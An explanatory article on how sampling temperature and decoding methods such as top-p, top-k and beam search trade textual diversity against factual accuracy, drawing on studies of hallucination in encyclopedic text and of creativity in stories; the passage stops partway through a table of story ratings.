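# The creativity–fidelity trade-off in language-model generation: sampling diversity, engagement and hallucination

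## How random word choice can produce both variety and error

The creativity–fidelity trade-off is the idea that whatever makes a language model's text more varied and inventive also makes it less accurate. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Chatbots and writing assistants run this program repeatedly, usually choosing each piece by a random draw. Users can often adjust the randomness through a setting called temperature. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, collected the usual advice, which is to use a low temperature for technical writing, code and factual questions, and a high one for poems, stories and brainstorming. A high temperature is said to cause more hallucination, meaning fluent content that is false or unsupported by a given source. Renze and Guven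 also found that the guides offering this advice rarely cite evidence for it.

### From scores to words

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands of entries. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. A decoding procedure then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next position. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

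$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Temperature, written T, divides the scores before the exponentials. If token *i* has score $s_i$, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The effect of temperature is easiest to see in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, $e^{(s_i-s_j)/T}$. A token whose score is two points higher than another's is about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5, 7 times as likely at T = 1 and 4 times as likely at T = 1.5. As T approaches zero, the top token takes all the probability and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. As T grows very large, all tokens approach equal probability. Temperature never changes the ranking, so if the top token is wrong, no temperature setting can make a correct token the most probable.

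Two other common methods exclude the lowest-ranked tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p to deal with the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together pose a real risk. If ten thousand unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in 100,000, each draw has a one in ten chance of picking one of them, and a twenty-token sentence contains two on average.

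Holtzman and colleagues preferred top-p to top-k sampling because the number of sensible next words varies with the context. Hundreds of nouns could follow "She walked into the", and a small *k* excludes most of them. Almost nothing but "America" fits after "the United States of", so a large *k* includes words that make no sense. Top-p keeps more words in the first case and fewer in the second.

Beam search involves no randomness. It holds several partial texts at once, extends each by one token, keeps the few with the highest total probability, and repeats. It can find more probable text than greedy decoding does. Suppose the most likely first token has probability 0.6 but its best continuation has only 0.3, for a product of 0.18, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9, for a product of 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the 0.6 token and misses the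 more probable pair. But high probability is a doubtful goal for open-ended writing, because text from greedy decoding and beam search tends to be bland and repetitive. This is the main reason people use sampling instead.

Users can no longer adjust the randomness of word choice in some models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers, a request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user posted a similar error from GPT-5 mini, which accepts only the default temperature of 1.

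### What counts as accurate, varied or creative

The standard advice treats several distinct properties of a text as one. Accuracy alone includes both factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with a source the model received, such as a document to summarise. If the document gives a wrong birth year, a summary that repeats it is faithful but not factual, and one that corrects it without comment is factual but unfaithful. "Hallucination" first referred to nonsense and unfaithful content, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but the word now also covers failures of factuality. "Fidelity" is a convenient term for factuality and faithfulness together.

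Sampling diversity is how much a model's sampled outputs vary, within one text or across several answers to one prompt. Outputs can differ in wording without differing in meaning. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all give the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues' error detector therefore samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and then measures the spread across groups.

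Creative output must be both novel and fit for its purpose, so variety alone is not enough. A page of random letters is novel but serves no purpose, and ten biographies that give one person ten different birth years are diverse but not creative. *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column in Communications of the ACM, discusses the prompt "draw like Dürer". A picture in some other style fails the prompt, while an exact copy of a Dürer from the training data satisfies it but adds nothing. A new picture in Dürer's style follows the prompt and adds something, but how inventive it is has to be judged separately.

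Engagement is how much people want to keep reading a text, reply to it or choose it, and researchers measure it through ratings, choices or use. A more engaging text isn't necessarily more creative, since a formulaic thriller can keep people reading for hours.

### One birth year, four candidates

Suppose that a model is writing a biography and has reached the words "she was born in". To keep things simple, treat each year as a single token and ignore all but four candidates: 1921 with a score of 4, 1912 with 2, 1923 with 1 and 1931 with 0. The temperature formula gives these probabilities:

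| Temperature | 1921 | 1912 | 1923 | 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 11.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1.5 | 68.1% | 18.0% | 9.2% | 4.7% |

If 1921 is correct, greedy decoding gets it right every time, and every error comes from random sampling. At T = 1, sampling gets this one fact wrong 17% of the time, and a biography contains many facts. If it states ten facts of this kind and the draws are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is the single-fact probability raised to the tenth power, which is about 81% at T = 0.5, 16% at T = 1 and 2% at T = 1.5.

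Truncation restores some of the lost accuracy. With p = 0.9 at T = 1, the two most likely years add up to 94%, so top-p drops the other two and the chance of 1921 rises to 88%. The chance of getting ten such facts all right is then about 28%. At T = 1.5 the distribution is flatter, so the same threshold lets in a third year.

Raising the temperature does most of its damage where the model's scores are already close. If 1921 had a single alternative scoring ten points lower, its probability would fall only from 99.995% at T = 1 to 99.87% at T = 1.5.

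Farquhar and colleagues found such errors in real answers. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, even though only the random seed changed. The researchers use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary in this way.

### Errors the model has learned

Now suppose that 1912 is the correct year. The scores and the table stay the same, but greedy decoding still writes 1921 and is now always wrong. Sampling gives the right answer about 2% of the time at T = 0.5, 11% at T = 1 and 18% at T = 1.5. More randomness now improves accuracy, but hardly enough to be useful, since even an enormous temperature would give 1912 only about one chance in four. The column in Communications of the ACM makes the general point that a model can hallucinate at low temperature whenever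 the wrong tokens have the higher probability.

False statements in the training data cause some of these mistakes, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that clean data would not prevent them all. No pattern lets a model infer a stranger's birthday, for example, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, they show that a model's error rate after pretraining (the initial stage, in which it learns to predict the next token) is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Later stages of training aim to correct such errors, so the bound applies to the model after pretraining,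 not to the finished product.

If a birthday never appeared in training, the model may spread its probability thinly over the whole calendar, and then greedy decoding is wrong about as often as sampling. Temperature only changes whether the wrong date stays the same from one answer to the next. A low temperature can therefore make a guess look like knowledge. It also hides the error from detectors that compare sampled answers, because they need the answers to differ. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

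Some errors come from what the model has learned and others from sampling, and the same set of probabilities can produce both. Suppose the model is calibrated at T = 1, so that across many questions with these same four scores, the first candidate is right 83% of the time, the second 11%, and so on. Greedy decoding always picks the first candidate, so it is right 83% of the time. The accuracy of sampling is each candidate's chance of being picked times its chance of being right, added up over all four candidates. This gives 82% at T = 0.5, 71% at T = 1 and 59% at T = 1.5. No decoding setting can remove the 17 points of error that the model has learned, and sampling adds about 13 more at T = 1 and 24 more at T = 1.5.

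Real models need not behave like this. Kalai and colleagues point out that pretraining pushes models toward calibration, but that a model whose later training had stopped it from hallucinating should be poorly calibrated. Renze and Guven gave nine models multiple-choice questions from standard tests and found no significant overall change in accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1, even though the wording of the answers grew more varied. (GPT-3.5, the only model they tested at higher temperatures, became much less accurate above 1 and scored zero by about 1.6.) On two of the ten subject exams, results on individual questions did change. At T = 0 the model got each question right on every attempt or on none. At higher temperatures it got some right some of the time, but the average hardly moved. The birth-year example predicts this if the losses on questions where the top answer is right roughly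 cancel the gains on questions where it is wrong.

### Building on a wrong token

The ten-fact calculation assumed that the facts are independent, but in running text they are not. Each sampled token stays in the context and affects the probabilities of all later tokens, so one unlucky draw can lead to several errors. Once the model has written the wrong birth year, "1912", a sentence about the Second World War will tend to describe a woman of about thirty. Invented details that fit the wrong year become more probable, and true details that conflict with it become less probable.

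In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this snowballing in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models gave "yes" or "no" as their first token more than 95% of the time, before any working, and then explained that answer. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and offered 13 × 745 as a factorisation. In a separate session, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false supporting claims as wrong when it saw them in isolation, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

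Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments, so random sampling did not cause the first mistake. They found similarly high rates when they repeated the experiments at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Left-to-right generation in general therefore tends to elaborate on errors, and sampling is only one possible source of the first error. The researchers suggested that beam search might help, since a partial text that began with the right answer could become more probable than one that began with the wrong answer as bad reasoning accumulated. They could not test this because OpenAI's interface did not offer beam search. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the same snowballing to false premises in the user's prompt and to repeated wrong answers earlier in the context.

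More recent models still do this. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), an automated checker with web search labeled each claim in long answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. Hard topics produce runs of errors on their own, so the comparison used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest model, 80% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 74% of those that followed a supported one, a ratio of 1.08. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71. The larger model made fewer errors in both situations and only the ratio got worse, so the title is a little alarming. The ratio also stayed above 1 at T = 0 and T = 0.5, on a smaller set of 32 prompts.

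A mixed answer can still contain a stretch of difficult material, so the ratio alone does not prove that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti provides better evidence through an intervention that shifted the model's probabilities away from tokens on which its disagreement with a larger model was unusual. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74%. The method needs information from the larger model, so a model working alone cannot use it.

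A ratio of 1.71 has only a small effect on the birth-year arithmetic. At T = 1, the chance that all ten facts are right stays at 16%, because the ratio applies only after a first error. The average number of errors rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The extra errors occur in passages that already contain an error, and they support one another, so a reader who checks the story for consistency will find it consistent.

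### Three links to test

The popular advice about temperature combines several claims that need separate evidence. The first is that varied sampling is linked to factual error, which it is. Mathematically, more varied sampling should increase errors where the right token leads by a modest margin, have almost no effect where the lead is large, and reduce errors where the model has learned the wrong answer, so experiments are needed to measure the effect in practice. The second is a supposed link between varied sampling and creativity or reader interest. The temperature formula does not guarantee this link, since it makes improbable tokens more frequent whether or not they are any good. Third, engaging text may be linked to unsupported detail, even without randomness. If training has rewarded a model for vivid or persuasive replies, invented specifics can be its most probable output, and greedy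 decoding will then produce them every time.

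## Encyclopedic text: varied sampling lowers factual accuracy

The effect of varied sampling on factual error is easiest to measure in encyclopedic text, which can be checked against Wikipedia. The research began with style, though. In 2019 the pressing problem was that language models produced bad prose when limited to their most probable words, and sampling solved it. Later that year, other researchers asked whether the sampled text was true.

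### Why the most probable text reads so badly

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as stuck if it ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding got stuck in 74% of its texts and beam search in 29%. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search soon produced little except the name of Mexico's national university, repeated. By the same definition, 0.28% of human texts were stuck, close to the 0.36% for top-p sampling with p = 0.95.

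The researchers found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears, so a method that always picks high-probability words cannot escape these loops once it enters one, but random sampling makes escape possible.

Human writing is also less predictable than greedy text. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives each token. Human text scored 12.4, or about 8% per token, while greedy text scored 1.5, or 67%. Sampling from the full vocabulary scored 22.7, or 4%, and top-p scored 13.1, close to human text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most predictable continuation is rarely worth writing. If they are right, greedy decoding would have the same problem with a larger model trained in the same way.

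They also asked people how typical each text seemed, and combined the ratings with the model's probabilities into a single score for quality and diversity. Top-p scored 0.97 and sampling from the full vocabulary scored 0.67. None of the paper's scores measures factual accuracy, so a text could match human writing on all of them and still be entirely made up. One top-p sample, about whales stranded in Western Australia, drifted into the decline of petrels, which are birds.

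### Checking the sentences against Wikipedia

Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, measured how varied sampling affects factual accuracy. They took the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017 and prompted a model with each page's title and first sentence to generate 256 more tokens. An automatic fact checker then searched Wikipedia for evidence on the first five sentences and labeled each one supported, refuted or unverifiable. Their main model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on news articles.

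| Decoding method | Distinct four-word sequences per text | Supported, among sentences with a verdict | Supported, among all sentences | Supported, among all sentences, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 143.5 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| Top-p | 136.7 | 70.8% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Greedy | 67.4 | 78.7% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
| Beam search | 59.5 | 84.5% | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Wikipedia itself | 222.5 | 93.0% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

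Beam search looks much better than top-p in the middle columns, but the last column shows that this is partly because it repeats itself. In five sentences, the checker supported about 1.3 from beam search and about 0.7 from top-p. Massarelli and colleagues then counted only the first of any sentences that had the same verdict and rested on the same evidence, which left both methods with about 0.6 supported sentences per text. More than half of beam search's supported sentences were repeats, compared with less than a fifth of top-p's. One sample passage in the paper just repeats a true sentence about Princess Margaret from the prompt again and again.

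So beam search produced fewer falsehoods than top-p, but it did not get more facts out of the model. With repeats removed, the checker still rated 81.6% of beam search's sentences that got a verdict as supported, against 68.9% of top-p's. Repetition explains the difference in the number of supported sentences, but not the difference in accuracy.

This comparison used unusually conservative sampling settings. The researchers tuned each method to produce the most distinct supported sentences, which gave p = 0.4 for top-p and k = 2 for top-k. At p = 0.4, the most likely token is the only candidate whenever its probability is at least 40%, so many steps are identical to greedy decoding. Accuracy fell as they raised p or k, and people commonly set p to 0.9 or higher. The table therefore probably understates how much ordinary sampling lowers accuracy.

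The bigger worry is the fact checker. It rated 7% of the sentences with a verdict as refuted even when the text was Wikipedia's own. Massarelli and colleagues had people check the texts for 200 of the prompts, and by their judgment the software had caught only 46% of the supported sentences and 6% of the refuted ones. It was missing nearly all of the false statements. The human verdicts were much harsher on every method:

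| Decoding method | Repetitions | Supported, among sentences with a verdict | Supported, among all sentences, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 16.0% | 41.4% | 20.1% |
| Greedy | 35.6% | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| Beam search | 38.7% | 64.6% | 20.1% |

Beam search again does better than top-k, and the pattern is clearer than before. Top-k's extra variety added many new false statements without adding any new true ones. The two methods tie exactly on distinct supported sentences, but the averages imply that roughly 29% of top-k's sentences were distinct and refuted, compared with 11% of beam search's.

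Greedy decoding involves no randomness, yet people surprisingly found it barely more accurate than top-k. With k = 2, top-k is close to greedy decoding, so this result does not show that sampling at normal settings preserves accuracy. It does suggest that much of beam search's advantage comes from comparing whole stretches of text, and only some from avoiding random draws. Beam search may also benefit from copying. In tests with a smaller model, its output overlapped with the relevant Wikipedia page about twice as much as greedy output did, and the prompt had already supplied that page's first sentence.

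All these prompts concerned famous subjects. When the researchers used random Wikipedia pages instead, the share of supported sentences fell, as expected if models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly.

### From 126 million to 530 billion parameters

Sampling may reduce factual accuracy less in larger models, which retain more facts from training. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, using five models trained on the same data. They built a test, FactualityPrompts, from FEVER, a collection of claims that annotators wrote by paraphrasing or altering sentences from Wikipedia. The test has 8,000 true prompts, such as one saying that shortness of breath is a symptom of lung cancer, and 8,000 false ones, such as one saying that *Modern Family* is a purely Dutch sitcom. Each model continued every prompt.

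The main measure is the named-entity error, the share of names in the continuation that do not appear on the relevant Wikipedia page. Software picks out the names and accepts partial matches, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". The measure skips questions, sentences without names, and sentences with words like "I" and "we", since these are often chat or opinion.

Diversity here is the number of distinct four-token sequences, relative to length, across ten continuations of the same prompt. These are the results for the true prompts:

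| Parameters | Entity error, top-p 0.9 | Entity error, greedy | Diversity, top-p 0.9 | Diversity, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Going from the smallest model to the largest lowered the error rate by about 30 points under top-p sampling and 28 under greedy decoding. Switching from top-p to greedy decoding had a smaller effect, lowering it by 12 to 15 points at every model size. Even so, the model with 8.3 billion parameters made fewer errors with greedy decoding than a model 64 times its size made with top-p.

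In this test, sampling raised the entity error rate almost as much in the largest model as in the smallest, by 12 points compared with 15. Errors under greedy decoding fell by more than half between the two models. Sampling therefore accounted for about a quarter of the smallest model's entity errors and more than a third of the largest model's.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.08 in diversity partly reflects how the score works. Greedy decoding writes the same text every time, so its ten continuations are identical and its score cannot exceed about 0.1. A score of 0.08 therefore means that roughly 80% of the sequences within a single text are distinct, while the smallest model's 0.03 means that only about 30% are. The scores are a fair guide for a user who wants ten different drafts, but someone who wants one readable page would find the largest model's greedy output much less monotonous than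 its score suggests. About 16% of that output still ended in repetition by the researchers' measure.

The entity measure can miss errors because a name can appear on the right page and still be part of a false sentence. The largest model, using greedy decoding to continue a line about the film *What's Eating Gilbert Grape*, repeated that the crew had shot it in Endora, Iowa, which is the fictional town where the story takes place. If the page mentions Endora, the measure counts the name as correct. The measure also counts a true name as an error if the page omits it.

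Lee and colleagues compared the measure with human fact-checking of 200 continuations. The correlation was −0.77 with one expert, also an author of the paper, and −0.46 with the majority vote of that expert and two crowd workers. Top-p sampling also scored lower than greedy decoding on a second measure, the share of continuations that follow directly from a Wikipedia sentence. For the largest model, this share was 11.8% under top-p and 31.9% under greedy decoding.

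False prompts produced more errors than true ones, and the gap grew with model size, from 4 points in the smallest model to 7 in the largest under top-p sampling. With greedy decoding, the largest model's gap was still 7 points. Given a prompt that called *Modern Family* Dutch, it described the show as the first Dutch series made in HD. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at recognizing what kind of text a prompt is and imitating it.

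They also read through the errors that the largest model made without any randomness, which are errors it has learned. Some were mix-ups, such as naming Gayle Forman as the author of *The Best of Me*, which is by Nicholas Sparks. Both write popular fiction for similar audiences. Others were fabrications, such as the claim that the father of the actor Samuel Witwer is a Lutheran minister.

Both studies used old models trained only to predict the next word, with no further training to follow instructions or answer questions helpfully. Varied sampling may lower accuracy by a different amount in newer models, whose error rates change only a little with temperature.

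### Random at the start of a sentence, cautious later

Both groups noticed that a random draw does more harm in some places than in others. The opening "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false yet, but only a few continuations are true, and a bad draw in the middle of a name or a date makes the sentence false. The obvious remedy is to sample more randomly early in the sentence, where randomness can send the text in a new direction, and less randomly as the sentence goes on.

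Massarelli and colleagues used delayed beam search, which draws the first few tokens of each new sentence at random and then finishes the sentence with beam search. The best version drew only one random token, from the 100 most probable. It raised the number of distinct four-word sequences from 60 to 112 and lowered the automatic checker's support rate from 84.5% to 79.0%. Longer random openings brought the results closer to those of top-k sampling.

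Human evaluators found a larger drop in accuracy, from 64.6% to 50.2%. They also found that delayed beam search produced the highest share of distinct supported sentences of any method they checked, 23.3%, and repeated itself less than plain beam search. A user who wants as many different true statements as possible and will check them might prefer it, but plain beam search is the better choice for someone who won't check, despite the repetition.

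Another fix forbade beam search from repeating any sequence of 20 tokens. It got the highest automatic score for distinct supported sentences, 15.3%, but human checkers rated it slightly below plain beam search because the model could still repeat the same meaning in slightly different words. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust small differences between automatic scores.

Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to top-p with a method called factual-nucleus sampling. It lowers the threshold p step by step through each sentence. For the *t*-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

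$$p_t=\max(\omega,\;p\,\lambda^{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the starting threshold, λ is the factor by which it shrinks at each token, and ω is a floor. After a full stop, the count starts again at *t* = 1. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the thresholds are:

| Token in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

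The formula would give 0.28 at the twelfth token, so the floor of 0.3 applies from then on. After that, whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 30%, the model always chooses it. If each word and the possessive ending count as one token each, "Lutheran" is the seventh token in the sentence about Witwer's father, and the threshold at that point would be 0.48.

In the earlier birth-year example, the model gave 1921 a probability of 83% at T = 1. The first threshold, 0.90, would also include 1912, but every later threshold is below 0.83, so a birth year after the first token always comes out as 1921. The method therefore removes all of the sampling error if 1921 is right, but makes the model wrong every time if 1912 is right.

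Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time to the model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the results for true prompts show what each part is for:

| Decoding | Entity error | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| With shrinking threshold | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| With restart at each sentence | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| With floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
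| With floor of 0.7 instead | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

All of the accuracy gain comes from shrinking the threshold. Without the restart, the threshold soon falls almost to zero and stays there, and the text loops much as it does under greedy decoding. The restart and the floor prevent most of this repetition but increase error by about one point.

The full method with a floor of 0.3 cut entity errors by 10.3 points, about four-fifths of the reduction greedy decoding achieves, but diversity fell substantially, from 0.88 to 0.55. A floor of 0.7 kept most of the diversity but lost about 40% of the accuracy gain.

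Using a lower p everywhere, with no schedule, can also reduce errors. Lee and colleagues tested ordinary top-p with thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.3 and found that factual-nucleus sampling made fewer entity errors at the same level of diversity. So errors depend on where the randomness is applied as well as how much there is.

Further training improved factual accuracy more than any decoding method did. Lee and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text with the page's title in front of every sentence, so that a sentence beginning "He previously served as a senator" was still identifiable as being about Barack Obama. They also made the models learn only from the second half of each sentence, where most of the facts are. Training on the same text without these changes had almost no effect on entity errors.

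After the modified training, the largest model's entity error rate with top-p at 0.9 fell from 33.3% to 18.3%, while its diversity was still 0.68. This error rate was lower than the 20.9% for the original model's most cautious text, produced with greedy decoding. It helped that the training text and the answer key both came from Wikipedia. The trade-off remained within the trained model, where factual-nucleus sampling reduced the error rate further, to 14.5%, but also reduced diversity to 0.33.

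### Adapting to what the model knows

A token's position in a sentence only roughly indicates its risk of introducing a factual error. A sentence that begins "In 1921" includes a factual detail by its second word, and many sentences could end in several different ways without becoming false. Later methods try to assess each token separately, usually from some sign of the model's uncertainty.

A flat distribution can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that many continuations are acceptable. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that is unsure who wrote a film's screenplay with a model that is about to start a new sentence. Both spread their probability over many tokens, but nearly all of the candidates are wrong in the first case and nearly all are fine in the second. Ordinary top-p admits more candidates in both cases, which adds useful variety at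 the start of a sentence but makes the model more likely to name the wrong screenwriter.

Their method separates the two cases by comparing models of different sizes. If larger models are much more certain about the next token than smaller ones, an answer probably exists and the small model just doesn't know it. If all sizes are equally uncertain, the next word is probably open. A small model with 70 million parameters learns to predict how uncertainty falls with size, and extrapolates to an imaginary model of infinite size. The method then sets the top-p threshold to

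$$p=e^{-d/T}$$

where *d* is the generating model's estimated excess uncertainty over the infinite model, and *T* is an adjustable setting unrelated to the sampling temperature. With T = 2, an excess of zero gives a threshold of 1, so every token stays in. An excess of 1 gives 0.61, and an excess of 2 gives 0.37.

On FactualityPrompts, this method beat ordinary top-p across the whole range of diversity with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. A simpler version that lowered the threshold whenever the distribution was flat did worse, which supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

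Human ratings were less conclusive. Raters compared continuations of 100 prompts and preferred the new method's factual accuracy in 26% of comparisons and top-p's in 20.5%, with ties in the rest. Chang and colleagues mark the differences in overall quality and fluency as statistically significant, but not the difference in factual accuracy. They also point out that some diversity comes from hallucination. A model that invents a different screenwriter each time scores well on counts of distinct words, so a method that prevents these inventions must produce more variety elsewhere to match that score.

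Work from 2025 mostly favors cautious sampling where the model is unsure. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) proposes varied sampling where the model has adequate knowledge and cautious sampling where it does not. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) reports that on reasoning tasks, sampling at highly uncertain steps causes serious errors and adds little diversity. Delayed beam search can still draw its one random token where the choice is widest, because an unexpected opening word in an encyclopedia entry only changes the subject of the sentence, whereas a wrong step in a calculation spoils what follows.

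Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, measured factual accuracy and diversity for a method that sets a new temperature at every token. The method uses signs of factual recall inside the model. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and one can convert the state after any layer into provisional probabilities for the next token. These probabilities tend to settle early for grammatical words, but for facts they keep changing until the last layers.

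The method uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare each layer's prediction with the final one, then averages the results over the layers. In the researchers' example sentence about Isaac Newton, the divergence at layer 15 is 11.5 for "Newton" and 7.1 for "he".

A large average difference lowers the temperature and a small one raises it. In the version that worked best, the temperature is 1 when the difference is at its typical level, and it halves each time the difference rises by a fixed amount σ:

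$$T_t=2^{(\bar{D}-D_t)/\sigma}$$

Here $D_t$ is the average difference at the current token and $\bar{D}$ is its typical value. If σ is 4, the temperature is 0.71 for a token whose difference is 2 above the typical value and 1.41 for one whose difference is 2 below. The researchers chose σ by trying a range of values on validation data.

They had Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, continue Wikipedia articles from their first 32 words. Accuracy is FactScore, which breaks a text into small claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports. Diversity is the percentage of words that are distinct. Each cell shows the score without the method and then with it:

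| Base method | FactScore | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling at T = 1 | 42.8 → 45.1 | 63.0 → 64.8 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 47.3 → 48.5 | 56.1 → 57.6 |
| Locally typical sampling | 50.0 → 52.6 | 56.0 → 57.1 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 53.5 → 55.5 | 49.0 → 49.7 |

(Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens that are about as surprising as the model expects the next token to be.)

Accuracy and diversity both improve across each row. The gains are small, and the table gives no margins of error, so the 1.2-point gain for top-p would not be convincing alone. But both scores also rose for all four base methods on news articles. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of top-p answers that were both true and informative rose from 40.3% to 44.2%, and the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 82.4% to 88.0%.

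The base methods rank in exactly opposite orders on accuracy and diversity. Switching from top-p to top-k raises FactScore by about 6 points, several times the gain from adding adaptive temperature to top-p, but lowers the distinct-word score by 7 points. Adaptive temperature improves this trade-off slightly but doesn't eliminate it.

Some competing methods raise accuracy but reduce diversity. DoLa, which favors tokens whose probability grows between the earlier and later layers, raised accuracy on a set of reasoning questions from top-p's 65.4% to 66.7%, but lowered the share of distinct two-word sequences from 74.1% to 66.9%. Luo and colleagues' method reached 68.6% accuracy and 75.7% distinct sequences. It also improved both scores on Llama models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and added at most 7% to the computation in their tests. They acknowledge that it may not correct inaccuracies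 the model learned from its training data.

*Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) describes a more recent method, which raises the probability of prompt-specific tokens and lowers that of generic ones. Its gains were mainly in diversity. With top-p sampling, it raised the score for distinct two-word sequences in continuations of Wikipedia text from 17.5 to 40.4. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose with all nine sampling methods tested, but the gain was statistically significant for only one.

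## Stories: whether a higher temperature makes them more creative or interesting

The main drawback of random sampling in encyclopedic text is factual error. Stories about invented people avoid this problem, though they can still contradict themselves, for example by giving a character two birth years. Popular advice recommends a high temperature for fiction, and some researchers even describe temperature as the setting that makes a model creative. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested that claim with readers in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*

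### One prompt at seven temperatures

The study used the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat and a single prompt, "Write a story." Only the temperature changed, in seven even steps from 0.001 to 2. At every temperature, top-k sampling (k = 50) limited the model to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so the output at T = 2 was less random than it would have been with temperature alone.

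The researchers used the story from greedy decoding as the reference, assuming it was close to the model's most typical answer to the prompt. They recruited 36 people, most of whom had little experience writing or reviewing stories. Each person read the greedy story and then rated five others from a pool of 31. The pool held five stories per temperature, except at 0.001, where the model produced only one that differed from the reference.

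Raters answered four questions on five-point scales. For two of them, they compared the story with the greedy one, judging its novelty (how dissimilar it was) and its typicality (how far it had the same form). For the other two, they judged the story alone. Cohesion is whether the sentences connect and the characters and events fit together, and coherence is how easily a reader can follow and understand the story. Peeperkorn and colleagues treat all four as necessary conditions for creativity. They scored coherence in reverse, so a higher number means a more confusing story.

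| Rating | Average | Change per unit of temperature | Standard error | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.12 | +0.31 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Typicality | 3.20 | −0.10 | 0.12 | No |
| Cohesion | 3.69 | −0.18 | 0.11 | No |
| Difficulty of following the story | 2.13 | +0.24 | 0.12 | Yes |

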